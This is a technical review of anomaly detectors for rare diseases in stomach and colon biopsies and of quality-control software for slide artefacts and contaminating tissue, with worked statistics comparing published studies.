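Outlier exposure reached an average AUROC of 0.950 for stomach slides and 0.910 for colon slides over five training runs. The researchers compared it with other detectors on the same collection. The table gives outlier exposure's results from a single run, so they differ slightly from these averages.

| Detector | Colon patches | Stomach patches | Colon slides | Stomach slides |
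|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.597 | 0.513 | 0.656 | 0.637 |
| Nearest neighbours, general image network | 0.547 | 0.611 | 0.664 | 0.739 |
| Nearest neighbours, CTransPath | 0.843 | 0.872 | 0.904 | 0.951 |
| CTransPath with further training on common patches | 0.862 | 0.896 | 0.889 | 0.935 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.915 | 0.944 |

The autoencoder performed close to chance on stomach patches. Dippel and colleagues suggest that the reason is the variety within the common findings, which is much greater than among the factory parts on which developers often test such models. The autoencoder was simple, though, so the result does not show that the diffusion detectors described earlier would do as poorly.

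With CTransPath's embeddings, the nearest-neighbour detector ranked whole slides about as well as outlier exposure did, and it needs no auxiliary slides or training. Outlier exposure was better on patches, by 6 points in the colon and 4 in the stomach, so its advantage is mainly in showing a pathologist where to look. The nearest-neighbour detector might improve with a newer encoder, since CTransPath is older than foundation models such as UNI and TITAN.

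Cancers were easier to detect than other rare findings. For cancers alone, Allerton gives AUROCs of 0.977 in the stomach and 0.969 in the colon. An AUROC is an average over the anomalous slides, so the AUROC for the other findings can be calculated from the overall and cancer-only figures. If the overall results count every slide equally, it is (0.950 − 0.60 × 0.977) / 0.40, or about 0.91, for the 40 other rare stomach slides and about 0.88 for the 69 other colon slides.

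### What the detector would do with 1,000 cases

The researchers also measured what share of cases the detector could clear at three levels of sensitivity. For the stomach, it cleared 36.2% at 100% sensitivity, 51.9% at 99% and 72.9% at 95%. For the colon, it cleared 4.2%, 5.0% and 38.2% at the same levels. These are most likely shares of the common cases, because their discussion refers to biopsies with frequent findings.

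Under that interpretation, we can convert the results to numbers of cases. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 stomach cases and 1,000 colon cases, and 100 of each are anomalous, which is close to the share in the Berlin collection.

| Organ and sensitivity | Common cases cleared | False alarms | Rare cases caught | Rare cases missed | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach, 100% | 326 | 574 | 100 | 0 | 15% |
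| Stomach, 99% | 467 | 433 | 99 | 1 | 19% |
| Stomach, 95% | 656 | 244 | 95 | 5 | 28% |
| Colon, 100% | 38 | 862 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Colon, 99% | 45 | 855 | 99 | 1 | 10% |
| Colon, 95% | 344 | 556 | 95 | 5 | 15% |

If the published shares are of all cases instead, the false alarms at 95% sensitivity fall to 176 in the stomach and 523 in the colon, so the difference between the organs remains.

At 95% sensitivity, the stomach detector would flag 339 of the 1,000 cases, and more than one in four of those would be anomalous. If a pathologist picked cases at random, about one in ten would be. The colon detector is much less useful because, at 99% sensitivity, it would flag 954 of the 1,000 cases.

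The detector has an AUROC of 0.910 on colon slides but clears only 4% of common cases at 100% sensitivity. Scoring one anomalous slide below every common slide lowers the AUROC by only 0.01, but that slide alone then sets the threshold for 100% sensitivity. Judging by the shares cleared, the two lowest-scoring anomalous slides were rated more normal than about 95% of the common ones. If the threshold is set to miss five anomalous slides instead of one, the share of common cases cleared rises from 5.0% to 38.2%.

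A few slides therefore have a large effect on these counts. If a threshold misses 5 of 100 anomalous slides, as in the table, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on future anomalous slides from the same mix of diseases is about 2% to 11%. The thresholds for 100% sensitivity are even less certain, because the researchers set them on the same slides they tested.

The counts assume one slide per case, but endoscopists often take several samples, so a case may include more than one slide, and one flagged slide is enough to hold back the whole case. If a case had two slides with independent scores, the stomach detector at 99% sensitivity would clear both in 27% (0.519²) of common cases, instead of 52% with one slide. Slides from one patient resemble each other, so the real figure should lie between 27% and 52%.

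### Three colon diseases that the detector missed

The missed colon diagnoses included intestinal spirochaetosis, pseudomelanosis coli and collagenous colitis. The Berlin collection has only ten slides with these diagnoses, but they are enough to lower the threshold needed for high sensitivity.

In *spirochaetosis*, bacteria form a fringe a few micrometres thick on the surface of the colon. The detector works at about 0.5 micrometres per pixel, so a 3-micrometre fringe is about 6 pixels wide. The fringe appears only in patches that include the surface, and the tissue beneath it can look normal.

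*Pseudomelanosis*, usually caused by long use of laxatives, is recognised mainly by the brown pigment it leaves in scavenger cells below the surface. During training, however, the researchers altered the colours of patches at random and turned one in five grey, so that the detector would not react to differences between stains. This probably also made it largely insensitive to brown pigment.

In *collagenous colitis*, a band of collagen under the surface grows thicker than about 10 micrometres, or 20 pixels. Collagen is normal in connective tissue, and only its amount and position are unusual here. The common slides contain plenty of connective tissue, and the researchers had removed similar patches from the auxiliary set. Nothing in the training rewarded the network for detecting a thicker band.

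All three conditions differ only slightly from ordinary colon, whereas the auxiliary slides show entirely different tissue. Dippel and colleagues describe the same weakness in inspecting factory parts, where random photographs are poor outliers for finding a cracked screw. Researchers in that field get better results by adding artificial defects to pictures of good screws and using those as outliers. A pathology version could add a fringe to normal patches or thicken their band of collagen, but it would mainly help detect changes that somebody had thought to imitate.

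Pseudomelanosis is harmless in itself, so a laboratory could reasonably decide that the detector need not find it. But collagenous colitis causes chronic watery diarrhoea and is treatable, so a missed case could leave a patient without treatment.

A single patch can also be too small to distinguish neighbouring stages between normal colon and cancer, so the researchers left low-grade adenomas out of training. These adenomas still received low anomaly scores, because their cells resemble those deep in normal colon glands. They make up about a third of the common colon slides, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on tissue the detector was never trained on.

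A leiomyoma, a benign tumour of smooth muscle, can look identical to normal muscle in a single patch. The two leiomyomas in the collection still received notable slide scores, because muscle in deep biopsies tends to score slightly higher than the lining. A deep biopsy of healthy muscle might therefore raise a false alarm. The researchers suggest combining several magnifications so that the score also reflects the size and surroundings of a suspicious area.

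### Do artefacts explain the high scores?

The detector might flag a slide with a rare disease only because the slide also has a fold or a tear. Machine-learning researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Dippel and colleagues checked for this effect by marking artefacts on the anomalous slides and scoring them separately.

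| Marked area | Colon patches, AUROC | Stomach patches, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.905 | 0.914 |
| Artefacts | 0.809 | 0.756 |

They conclude that artefacts had no major influence on the results. In support of this, diseased areas usually scored higher than artefacts and so contributed more to the slide score. But artefact patches also outscored common patches much more often than chance would predict, about four times in five in the colon. On a slide with a small lesion and a large fold, the fold could supply much of the top 10% of patch scores. Rescoring the slides without the artefacts would show directly how often this happened.

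The same figures show that the detector is a mediocre check on slide quality. It flags enough artefacts to cause false alarms, but misses too many to find badly prepared slides consistently.

### The test on slides from Munich

The researchers applied the Berlin detectors to 192 stomach slides and 157 colon slides from Munich without retraining them. The AUROC for the stomach was 0.945, almost the same as in Berlin. For the colon it was 0.859, about 5 points lower than in Berlin.

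The researchers made the two collections more alike before the test. They excluded Munich slides with pronounced tears of a kind not produced by the Berlin laboratory, whether the diagnosis was common or rare. They also graded the inflammation in colon slides from 0 to 3 and matched the grades to those in Berlin. Both steps make it easier to study how well the detector recognises disease on another scanner. But a hospital using the detector would have torn slides too, so its results could be worse.

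The Munich collection also has a different mix of diseases, which changes the AUROC even if the scanner has no effect. In the stomach, 24 of the 28 anomalous slides (86%) show a malignant tumour, compared with 60% in Berlin. If the detector performed as well on cancers and on other findings as it did in Berlin, its AUROC on the Munich mix would be about 0.967. The observed AUROC is 0.945, about 2 points lower, and comparing the two cities' overall AUROCs would understate this drop because Munich's mix is easier. With only 28 anomalous slides, chance could also explain a difference of this size.

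The anomalous colon slides from Munich were a harder mix than those from Berlin. Collagenous colitis and pseudomelanosis account for 16% of them (15 of 94), compared with 7% in Berlin. If the detector ranks these two diseases no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.910 on the Berlin mix would drop to about 0.871 on the Munich mix, which would explain most of the observed fall. The common slides differ as well. In Munich, 56% are low-grade adenomas and 17% show normal tissue, compared with 32% and 50% in Berlin. The lower AUROC on Munich's colon slides is therefore weak evidence that a new scanner harms the detector.

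Tests that changed the training but left the slides unchanged give better evidence. The next table shows slide AUROCs from a single training run. The last row is the researchers' usual setting, which applies strong colour changes during training and averages each patch's score over ten altered copies.

| Setting | Berlin stomach | Munich stomach | Berlin colon | Munich colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
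| Crops only during training | 0.958 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.826 |
| No averaging over copies | 0.947 | 0.876 | 0.911 | 0.822 |
| Usual setting | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.915 | 0.846 |

On Berlin slides, neither the colour changes nor averaging over altered copies helped much, and the colour changes slightly lowered the stomach result. In Munich, averaging raised the stomach AUROC by more than 5 points. A developer who tested only on the Berlin slides would have had little reason to include either step. The colour changes may also have made pseudomelanosis harder to find, so they could improve results on a new scanner but cause the detector to miss a disease.

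### Would it catch any cancer?

According to the study's abstract, the detector should by design find "any pathological alteration in the diagnostic tail", including rare primary and metastatic cancers. The three colon diseases it missed contradict this general claim. The narrower claim about cancer has more support. The Berlin collection has 91 slides of malignant tumours, covering 24 diagnoses across the two organs, and the detector ranked them well without having learned any of them.

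Even with an AUROC of 0.977, the detector may miss some cancers. If one of the 60 stomach cancers scored lower than half of the common slides, the AUROC would fall by only about 0.008.

Given how the detector works, it seems most likely to miss small tumours and cancers that resemble tissue in its normal pool. A small tumour in a large sample can go undetected because the software averages the top 10% of patches. Marginal zone lymphoma, a slow-growing cancer of immune cells, can look much like severe bacterial gastritis, which is part of the normal pool. Some well-formed cancers have glands that resemble healthy ones. Lymphoma is the easiest of these to study, with seven stomach slides in Berlin and eight in Munich, but 15 slides are too few to establish a low miss rate.

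Outlier exposure has also done badly elsewhere, as in Kahya and colleagues' test on rare lung cancers, though the underlying classifier may have already discarded the relevant features. The good results in Berlin came from a particular combination of outliers and training, and may not carry over to other detectors that use the method.

### Could AI handle a third of cases?

In LMU's announcement *AI in medicine* (2024), Frederick Klauschen, a senior member of the research team, says that AI can automatically diagnose normal findings and some diseases in "around a quarter to a third of cases". He adds that the new detector could help prioritise the remaining cases. Pathologists still need to confirm the diseases the detector identifies, according to the same announcement.

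The estimate fits the results for the stomach. The detector cleared 36.2% of common stomach cases at 100% sensitivity, which is 33% of all stomach cases if 10% are anomalous. The equivalent share for the colon is 4%. A laboratory with equal numbers of stomach and colon cases would clear about 18% of them. It could clear 26% if it accepted 99% sensitivity, but nine in ten of the cleared cases would be from the stomach.

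After the detector clears a case, a diagnostic model still has to tell bacterial gastritis, which needs antibiotics, from normal tissue. If that model had a hypothetical error rate of 3% on the 326 stomach cases cleared at 100% sensitivity, about ten patients per 1,000 would receive a wrong diagnosis even though the detector had missed no anomalies.

The estimate is therefore of how much work a laboratory might save on stomach biopsies if a good diagnostic model handled the cases the detector cleared. The study did not put the detector into routine use, where it would process cases in the order they arrive and someone would have to follow up the ones it cleared.

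### Work since 2024

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the study on new stomach or colon biopsies. Researchers have since tested related ideas on other tissue. Song and colleagues, for example, cite the Berlin study but look for metastases in lymph nodes, and Graf and colleagues prefer methods that need no outliers for training.

The closest match in subject is *PatchLens* (2026), a Duke University master's thesis on finding and displaying anomalies in gastrointestinal slides. It reports detecting intestinal metaplasia with few false alarms on normal tissue and areas of blood. Metaplasia is a single change that stomach pathologists see often, so the result does not show whether the detector would find dozens of rare diseases.

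Models trained to recognise named diseases have gone further in clinical trials than anomaly detectors. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* describes a prospective evaluation, planned before the cases arrived, at several National Health Service (NHS) centres in Wales. It tested Ibex Gastric, a commercial system that sorts tissue into 34 groups. To train the system, 31 senior pathologists from 12 laboratories labelled 1.7 million patches from 4,273 slides, and the developers included extra examples of rare conditions.

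This approach, collecting enough rare examples to teach the model directly, is the main alternative to anomaly detection. It should work better for diseases with enough slides, and it can name the disease for the pathologist instead of only giving a warning. But it requires far more labelling, and it cannot cover a disease for which the developers have no slides. A laboratory could use both, with the detector checking for anything outside the 34 groups.

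Mayall, Mayall and Bodger reported in 2026 that an NHS laboratory had developed and introduced its own AI system to triage biopsies of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. They found high diagnostic accuracy and faster results for coeliac disease and other non-cancerous abnormalities. Dippel's statement in *Towards robust generalizable machine learning models for computational pathology* (2025) that pathology AI has not yet moved into routine diagnosis was therefore too sweeping by 2026, at least for duodenal biopsies.

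The duodenum is a safer place to start than the stomach because serious disease is rarer there. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* reviewed 6,245 biopsies at a large British hospital and found that 73.8% were normal and at least 8.8% showed changes linked to coeliac disease. Only 0.64% contained cancer or a precancerous change. The audit estimated that a system that recognised only these two common categories, normal and coeliac-related, and passed everything else to a pathologist could remove more than 80% of the work.

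Because cancer is so rare in these biopsies, a system that missed 5% of the serious cases would miss one in about every 3,100 biopsies. The Berlin detectors could not be used here as they stand, because they were trained to treat small intestine as an outlier. A new detector would need common duodenal slides as its normal pool, and about 100 would be enough to train it if the results from the stomach and colon hold there. Measuring its miss rate for cancer would take far longer, because only 0.64% of biopsies are serious cases and a laboratory would have to collect more than 15,000 consecutive biopsies to find 100 of them.

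## Blurred, folded and ink-marked slides

Nearly every scanned slide contains artefacts, so a laboratory sees them far more often than rare diseases. *GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024) measured artefacts on slides from 19 pathology departments and in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of cancer slides that many researchers use to train and test models. In TCGA, artefacts covered about 2–10% of the slide area. A detector that flagged every slide with an artefact would flag almost all of them, so a useful one has to pick out artefacts that are large enough, or badly enough placed, to change the diagnosis.

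| Artefact | Usual cause | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Scanner focus, or a slice of uneven thickness | Fine detail in the nuclei disappears |
| Fold | Cutting and mounting the slice | Two layers of tissue overlap and look dark |
| Air bubble | Fitting the cover glass | Tissue under the bubble is distorted or out of focus |
| Pen mark | Ink on the glass | Colour covers the tissue |
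| Dark spot | Dust or scratches | Small areas are hidden |
| Thread | A fibre lying over the tissue | Tissue is hidden and the area around it blurred |
| Floater | Tissue from another patient | Sharp, well-stained tissue that does not belong there |

Pen marks are a bigger problem in research collections than in routine work. *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence*, which describes the quality-control tool PathProfiler, links many of the unusable areas in the TCGA research collection to ink. Hospitals that diagnose on screen usually scan a slide before any pathologist can write on it, so a detector's results on blur and folds matter more to them than those on pen marks.

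### How artefacts change a diagnosis

Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) added artefacts to images by computer to measure the effect of each defect separately (*Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*). They tested a prostate cancer model on six sets of 120,000 patches. Each set had 50,000 patches of tumour, 50,000 of benign glands and 20,000 of other tissue. They kept only patches that the model classified correctly without artefacts, so every later error came from the artefact.

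Blur caused errors even when a pathologist would have accepted the image. At the second-lightest of 16 blur levels, the model missed 2,476 of 50,000 tumour patches, or about 5%, and heavier blur caused more errors. The patches it missed mostly showed either well-differentiated tumours, whose glands look almost normal, or very little tumour, such as a single gland.

For the other artefacts, the researchers report an F1 score, which combines both kinds of error. If TP is the number of tumour patches found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of tumour patches missed, then

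F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The score started at 1 for every set. A thread across the patch lowered it to as little as 0.92, and stretching the tissue lowered it to between 0.96 and 0.98. Stretching caused both missed cancers and false alarms, with more false alarms than any other artefact, while blur mainly caused the model to miss cancer. Missing cancer is the more dangerous error, because a pathologist will normally check an area that the model marks as tumour but may never look at one that it marks as benign.

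Most tumours fill many patches, so missing 5% of tumour patches does not mean missing 5% of cancers. The risk of missing a cancer is greatest when a biopsy has only a few malignant glands and all of them are in the blurred area. The researchers did not test folds, which are hard to imitate by computer, or pen marks, though both defects are common.

Weng and colleagues found that artefacts led a bowel cancer tool to report tumour in 7 of 33 benign regions, and a lung cancer tool to do so in 18 of 105. When quality-control software masked the artefacts first, all of these errors disappeared. But masking only removes the damaged area from the analysis and cannot recover a tumour under a fold, so Weng and colleagues suggest that a pathologist review the slide when the masked area is large.

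### Tissue from another patient

Floaters get onto a slide from a dirty tool, a shared processing bath or the water in which technicians float the slices. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys that found contaminants, averaging 1 square millimetre, on up to 3% of slides. About 0.4% of the contaminants carried a high risk of causing a misdiagnosis. In a laboratory that produces a million slides a year, that would be up to 120 slides.

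The researchers trained three models on placentas and one on prostate biopsies, then added patches of other tissues to the test slides. They left the patient's own patches unchanged, so the slides still contained everything needed for a correct diagnosis.

All four models made more errors with at least one contaminant. In the prostate test, the model wrongly reported cancer in 20 of 314 cancer-free samples before contamination, and in about 51 after the researchers added 10 patches of bladder for every 100 patches of prostate. They then added to every sample the ten bladder patches to which the model gave the most weight. These patches cover only 0.033 square millimetres, but the model reported cancer in 97% of the cancer-free samples. The bladder slide showed a low-grade tumour, so the model was reacting to real tumour from a different patient.

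So few patches can change the result because of the way these models combine patches. The model gives each patch embedding hᵢ a raw score uᵢ, turns the scores into weights, and averages the embeddings:

z = Σ aᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

Suppose 1,000 patches from the patient have a raw score of 0 and ten contaminating patches have a score of 5. The contaminants make up 1% of the patches but receive 10 × e⁵ / (10 × e⁵ + 1,000), or about 60%, of the weight. These scores are invented, but Irmakci and colleagues found that many contaminants received more weight per patch than the patient's own tissue.

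Some of the tests resemble ordinary practice, since placentas often arrive with loose blood, which can make up a third of the tissue on a slide. With 20 patches of blood for every 100 of placenta, a placental lesion classifier wrongly reported a clot in about 27 slides, up from 4. Other results are harder to apply to hospitals, because the researchers used only one slide of each contaminating tissue and chose the ten bladder patches to impair performance the most.

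Software that looks for blur and folds will usually miss a floater, because the tissue is in good condition. A detector trained on one organ has a better chance of catching it. The Berlin stomach detector, for example, learned to give high scores to tissue from other organs. But a floater of 1 square millimetre fills only about 15 patches of 512 × 512 pixels at 20× magnification. If a slide has 1,500 patches and its score is the average of the highest-scoring 10%, the floater would make up only a tenth of the patches averaged, so the slide might still pass.

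Irmakci and colleagues doubt that a screening model can solve the problem. They argue that it would have to recognise every tissue and disease, and that a model that good would make the specialised diagnostic model unnecessary. This is a strong objection to software that deletes contaminants automatically, because the software must distinguish a floater from a rare disease. It is a weaker objection to a detector that only refers findings to a pathologist, since a pathologist should review both.

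### Software that looks for listed defects

Older quality-control tools use fixed rules. HistoQC, for example, uses properties such as colour and sharpness to find blur, pen marks, air bubbles and the edge of the glass. Weng and colleagues cite an independent test on 49 slides in which HistoQC's F1 score for artefacts was 0.54, and another evaluation in which its AUROC for recognising clean tissue was 0.67.

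GrandQC, a tool from Weng and colleagues, learns from examples. One network separates tissue from glass. A second, trained on 420 slides with hand-drawn outlines, labels each pixel as clean tissue or as one of several defects, including blur, folds, pen marks, air bubbles and dark spots. The tool takes less than a minute per slide on an ordinary graphics card.

On 318 test slides, GrandQC had a Dice score (the F1 score calculated on pixels) of 0.919 to 0.938 for clean tissue, depending on the magnification. This score does not give the share of artefacts that GrandQC finds, and it is easily high when most tissue is clean. If 90% of the area were clean, software that found no artefacts would score 0.947. The GrandQC test is harder than that example because a technician deliberately produced slides with many artefacts.

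The main weakness of a fixed list is that the software must fit everything into one of its categories. GrandQC misclassified the dark pigment in some melanomas as air bubbles. Weng and colleagues added melanomas to the training slides, which helped, but heavily pigmented melanomas of the eye can still cause the error. They advise users to ignore the air-bubble category on such slides, which prevents the software from masking the tumour but means real bubbles are missed. At one hospital, GrandQC also labelled a lot of fat as dark spots. It has no category for floaters or blood, and Weng and colleagues did not train it for immunohistochemistry.

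### Detectors that learn only clean tissue

A one-class detector trains only on clean tissue, so it needs no outlines of artefacts and could in principle find a defect that nobody has listed. *DiffusionQC*, whose scoring by predicted noise is described earlier, is one such detector. Wang, Zhou and colleagues reported that it reached an F1 score of 0.784 on 24 TCGA slides, slightly above GrandQC's 0.762.

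Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) rebuilt the detector from its published description for *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* because the original code was not available. They tested it on the same 24 slides and compared its results with the masks GrandQC's developers had released for 21 of them. The first four rows below give the share of the annotated area each method found.

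| Measure | GrandQC | Rebuilt diffusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 96.3% | 89.2% |
| Pen marks | 98.0% | 52.6% |
| Folds | 81.9% | 45.5% |
| Air bubbles | 96.7% | 57.7% |
| Clean slides: share of tissue flagged | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| F1 score | 0.755 | 0.688 |

GrandQC found more of every type of artefact than the diffusion detector did, with a similar share of false alarms. The gap may be partly because the researchers trained their rebuilt diffusion detector on 2,185 clean patches, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues reported using 63,000. But the diffusion detector also had an advantage, because the researchers tuned its cutoffs on the test slides and used GrandQC's masks as released.

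The difference in F1 score is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.068 in favour of the diffusion detector to 0.213 in favour of GrandQC. Four of the 24 slides contain 70% of the scored artefact area, so they largely decide the result. Moutselos and Maglogiannis express this as an effective sample size. If wᵢ is the artefact area on slide i, then

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

This would equal 24 if every slide had the same artefact area, but here it is only 6.2. GrandQC's score also depends on how its dark spot category is treated, because the annotators did not mark dark spots as a separate defect. If those detections do not count, its F1 score falls to 0.691, almost the same as the diffusion detector's.

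The figures for blur are probably too high for both methods. The researchers used a tissue mask based on colour and brightness to avoid scoring empty glass. Blurred tissue is paler and less colourful, so the mask excluded 41% of the annotated blur but only 3% of the air bubbles. The diffusion detector found 89% of the blur that remained, which is 53% of all the annotated blur.

#### The same software on ovarian cancer

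GrandQC did much worse on slides from Edinburgh. *The APL Doesn't Fall Far From The Tree* (Agasi, Gourley and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two other methods on 15 ovarian cancer slides. The detector from *HistoART* (2025) builds on a foundation model and learns from labelled artefacts. The paper's own method, Artefact Prototype Learning (APL), uses no labels.

APL starts with a large collection of unlabelled patches, both clean and damaged. It scores each patch's embedding on how unusual its direction is, how few close neighbours it has, and how large its Mahalanobis distance is. Patches in the top 1% on at least two of these measures become candidate artefacts. APL groups the candidates into artefact prototypes and builds eight tissue prototypes from ordinary patches. A new patch's score is its highest similarity to an artefact prototype minus its highest similarity to a tissue prototype.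 The final version uses the clearest cases to train a small classifier.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for HistoART and 0.66 for GrandQC. The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each artefact. This area is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

| Artefact | GrandQC | HistoART | APL | Chance |
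|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Dark spots | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Pen marks | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Folds | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Blood | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

All three methods detected folds poorly, and APL did barely better than chance. A fold is still the patient's own tissue, so its embedding may stay close to that of flat tissue. But folds and blood each made up less than 1% of the artefact patches, so the results for both are very uncertain.

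GrandQC's result is hard to reconcile with its success on TCGA. A detector that found 96% of artefacts and flagged 4% of clean patches would have an AUROC of at least 0.96. Agasi and colleagues found that GrandQC often marked too much tissue as blurred. Differences in annotation may also contribute, because they counted patches that were mostly empty as artefacts. But GrandQC also scored low on blur alone, so empty patches cannot fully explain the result. A hospital should test GrandQC on its own slides before relying on the published accuracy.

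The other two methods raised false alarms on real tissue. In the examples Agasi and colleagues inspected, HistoART flagged fat and APL flagged necrosis, which often occurs in cancers. On ovarian slides from several American hospitals, APL's AUROC fell to 0.84, or 0.75 if it kept the prototypes it had learned in Edinburgh.

### How fat and lung tissue became anomalies

A detector will predictably flag fat by mistake if the normal pool contains too little of it. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, traced this problem to the separation of tissue from glass, a step that most studies barely mention. They used the 16 slides that had supplied the training patches for their rebuilt detector: nine of lung, three of breast, two of stomach, one of cervix and one frozen section of normal tissue.

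The original software separated tissue from glass by saturation, or how strongly coloured each pixel is. It set the cutoff on each slide with Otsu's method, which tries every possible value and keeps the one that maximises

w₀w₁(μ₀ − μ₁)².

Here w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels below and above the cutoff, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average saturations of the two groups. This method works well when the two groups are pale glass and coloured tissue. A patch entered the normal pool if it did not overlap an annotated artefact and at least half of it counted as tissue.

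Fat and lung tissue often fail that rule. In a stained slice, fat cells and the air sacs of the lung are mostly empty white space with thin walls, so more than half of a patch of either can look like glass even when the tissue is healthy and well prepared. On one lung slide, the software missed 52% of the tissue that a better method found.

A different error occurred on three slides with thick ink. Tissue filled most of these images, and the cutoff fell between pale and dark tissue instead of between glass and tissue. The software kept the ink and the darkest tissue and rejected ordinary tissue, including some cancer. As a result, 155 of the 2,185 patches in the "clean" pool had ink on them.

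Moutselos and Maglogiannis then built a second pool of patches, using local entropy to find tissue. Local entropy measures how much pixel values vary in a small area, so thin walls around white spaces count as tissue while smooth glass does not. This method excluded 107 of the original patches and added 993. After the researchers removed patches with ink, 2,969 remained.

#### The effect on clean slides

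The researchers divided the 16 slides into four groups, each with one slide free of annotated artefacts. They trained the detector on three groups and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. The main result is the share of tissue on the four clean slides that the detector wrongly flagged.

| Normal pool | Clean tissue flagged |
|---|---|
| Original, based on saturation | 10.2% |
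| Original without the ink patches | 10.3% |
| Based on entropy, without ink | 1.6% |
| Based on entropy, cut to the size of the original without ink | 1.3% |
| Based on GrandQC's tissue masks | 0.9% |

Removing the ink made no difference, so the improvement came from the new way of finding tissue. The smaller version of the new pool worked just as well, so the larger number of patches was not the cause. Giving less weight to slides with many patches also had no effect. When the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, the share fell from 9.3% to 1.2%.

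The amount of white space in each pool also fits this explanation. Near-white pixels made up 11% of the original pool without ink, 22% of the entropy-based pool and 23% of the GrandQC-based pool. False alarms fell as this share rose, with most of the drop between the first two pools. A laboratory could calculate the share for its own pool in minutes, without labels or training.

The detector's errors in predicting the noise also changed as expected. The new pool reduced the average error by 0.039 on held-out patches with large white spaces, but by only 0.007 on denser tissue. Graf and colleagues saw the same kind of false alarm on glycogen-poor mouse liver.

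The original evaluation missed part of the problem because the same saturation rule was also used to choose which areas to score. Much of the fat and lung tissue left out of training was also left out of the test. When Moutselos and Maglogiannis scored only the tissue found by the old rule, the false-alarm share fell from 7.7% to 1.3%, a smaller improvement than in the main result.

#### What the detector still missed

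The new pool did not reduce the detector's ability to find artefacts, but that ability was low for two of the four types.

| Artefact | Area found, original pool | Area found, entropy-based pool |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Pen marks | 52.1% | 58.4% |
| Folds | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| Air bubbles | 8.6% | 10.2% |

The detector misses about 85% of the folded area and 90% of the air-bubble area. These figures count only artefacts inside the old saturation mask, which tends to exclude badly blurred tissue, so the detector probably finds less than 67% of all blurred tissue.

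Scores for folds and bubbles were higher in the earlier test on 24 slides, but that test used different slides, and the researchers had tuned the cutoffs on those same slides. The 57.7% for bubbles also came from a very small bubble area on just two slides, so its confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 95%. The lower figure of 10.2% comes from about 60 times as much bubble area.

### A different detector, a different error

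Moutselos and Maglogiannis also trained a nearest-neighbour detector on the same pools, using embeddings from a newer version of the UNI foundation model. Changing the pool helped this detector much less, reducing the share of clean tissue it flagged from 10.6% to 9.0%. The two detectors also failed on different slides. The diffusion detector flagged 47% of a breast slide with a lot of fat when trained on the original pool, and 7% when trained on the new one. The nearest-neighbour detector flagged about 14% of the same slide with either pool.

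However, it flagged 98% of the frozen section, while the diffusion detector flagged about 7%. Laboratories make frozen sections by freezing tissue instead of embedding it in wax, often to get an answer during surgery, and the result looks different under the microscope. When this slide was in the test group, the training pool contained only wax-embedded tissue.

The researchers count the 98% as false alarms because the slide has no annotated artefacts. For a laboratory, those alarms could be correct. If the diagnostic model was never trained on frozen sections, somebody should check its answer even when the section is perfect.

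The nearest-neighbour detector also flagged about half of a clean lung slide, and the researchers could not explain why. With the new pool, it therefore flagged about half or more of the tissue on two of the four clean slides, but only 9% across all four combined. Every area of tissue has equal weight in the combined figure, so large slides with few flags outweigh the failures on smaller ones.

### The test on outside slides

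Moutselos and Maglogiannis used SlideInspect, a collection from several centres, as an outside test. Of its 289 H&E images, 55 have no annotated artefacts. They trained one detector on the new pool from all 16 slides and compared it with the original.

The share of clean tissue flagged fell from 22.6% to 17.7%, a ratio of 0.78. The confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.505 to 1.002, so it just includes 1, which would mean no improvement. When the researchers scored the tissue outlined by hand, the ratio was 0.806, with an interval from 0.671 to 0.988. They had decided in advance to call the improvement confirmed only if the ratio was at most 0.8 and the whole interval lay below 1. Neither result met both conditions, because the first interval extended slightly above 1 and the second ratio was slightly above 0.8. Some improvement is therefore likely, but it is far smaller than the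 sixfold reduction on the TCGA slides.

The remaining false alarms varied greatly between organs. With the new pool, the detector flagged 31% of clean breast tissue and 28% of clean prostate tissue, but only 2.5% of clean liver tissue. About three-quarters of the pool came from lung. The rest included breast but not prostate or liver, so an organ's absence from the pool does not by itself explain the differences.

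The detector sets its cutoff between the 65th and 75th percentiles of the errors on all the test images, which may be part of the problem. Before any smoothing, 25–35% of the tissue in the batch will always lie above that cutoff, however clean the slides are. A clean slide gets few flags only if other slides in the batch have larger errors. A cutoff set in advance on a hospital's own clean slides, as described earlier, would avoid this dependence on the other slides, but the researchers did not test one.

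Both pools used the same cutoff rule, so the comparison between them is fair. But under that rule, the 1.6% from the TCGA slides depends on the other three slides in each test group, so a laboratory should not expect the same false-alarm rate.

### What 16 slides can show

Sixteen slides were enough to test whether changing the normal pool affects false alarms. The researchers used the same slides, detector and training method each time and changed one thing at a time, so each slide served as its own control. The flagged share fell in all four test groups and in both training runs. If the pool had no effect and each group were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The size of the drop is better evidence, because it was about ten times the difference between training runs.

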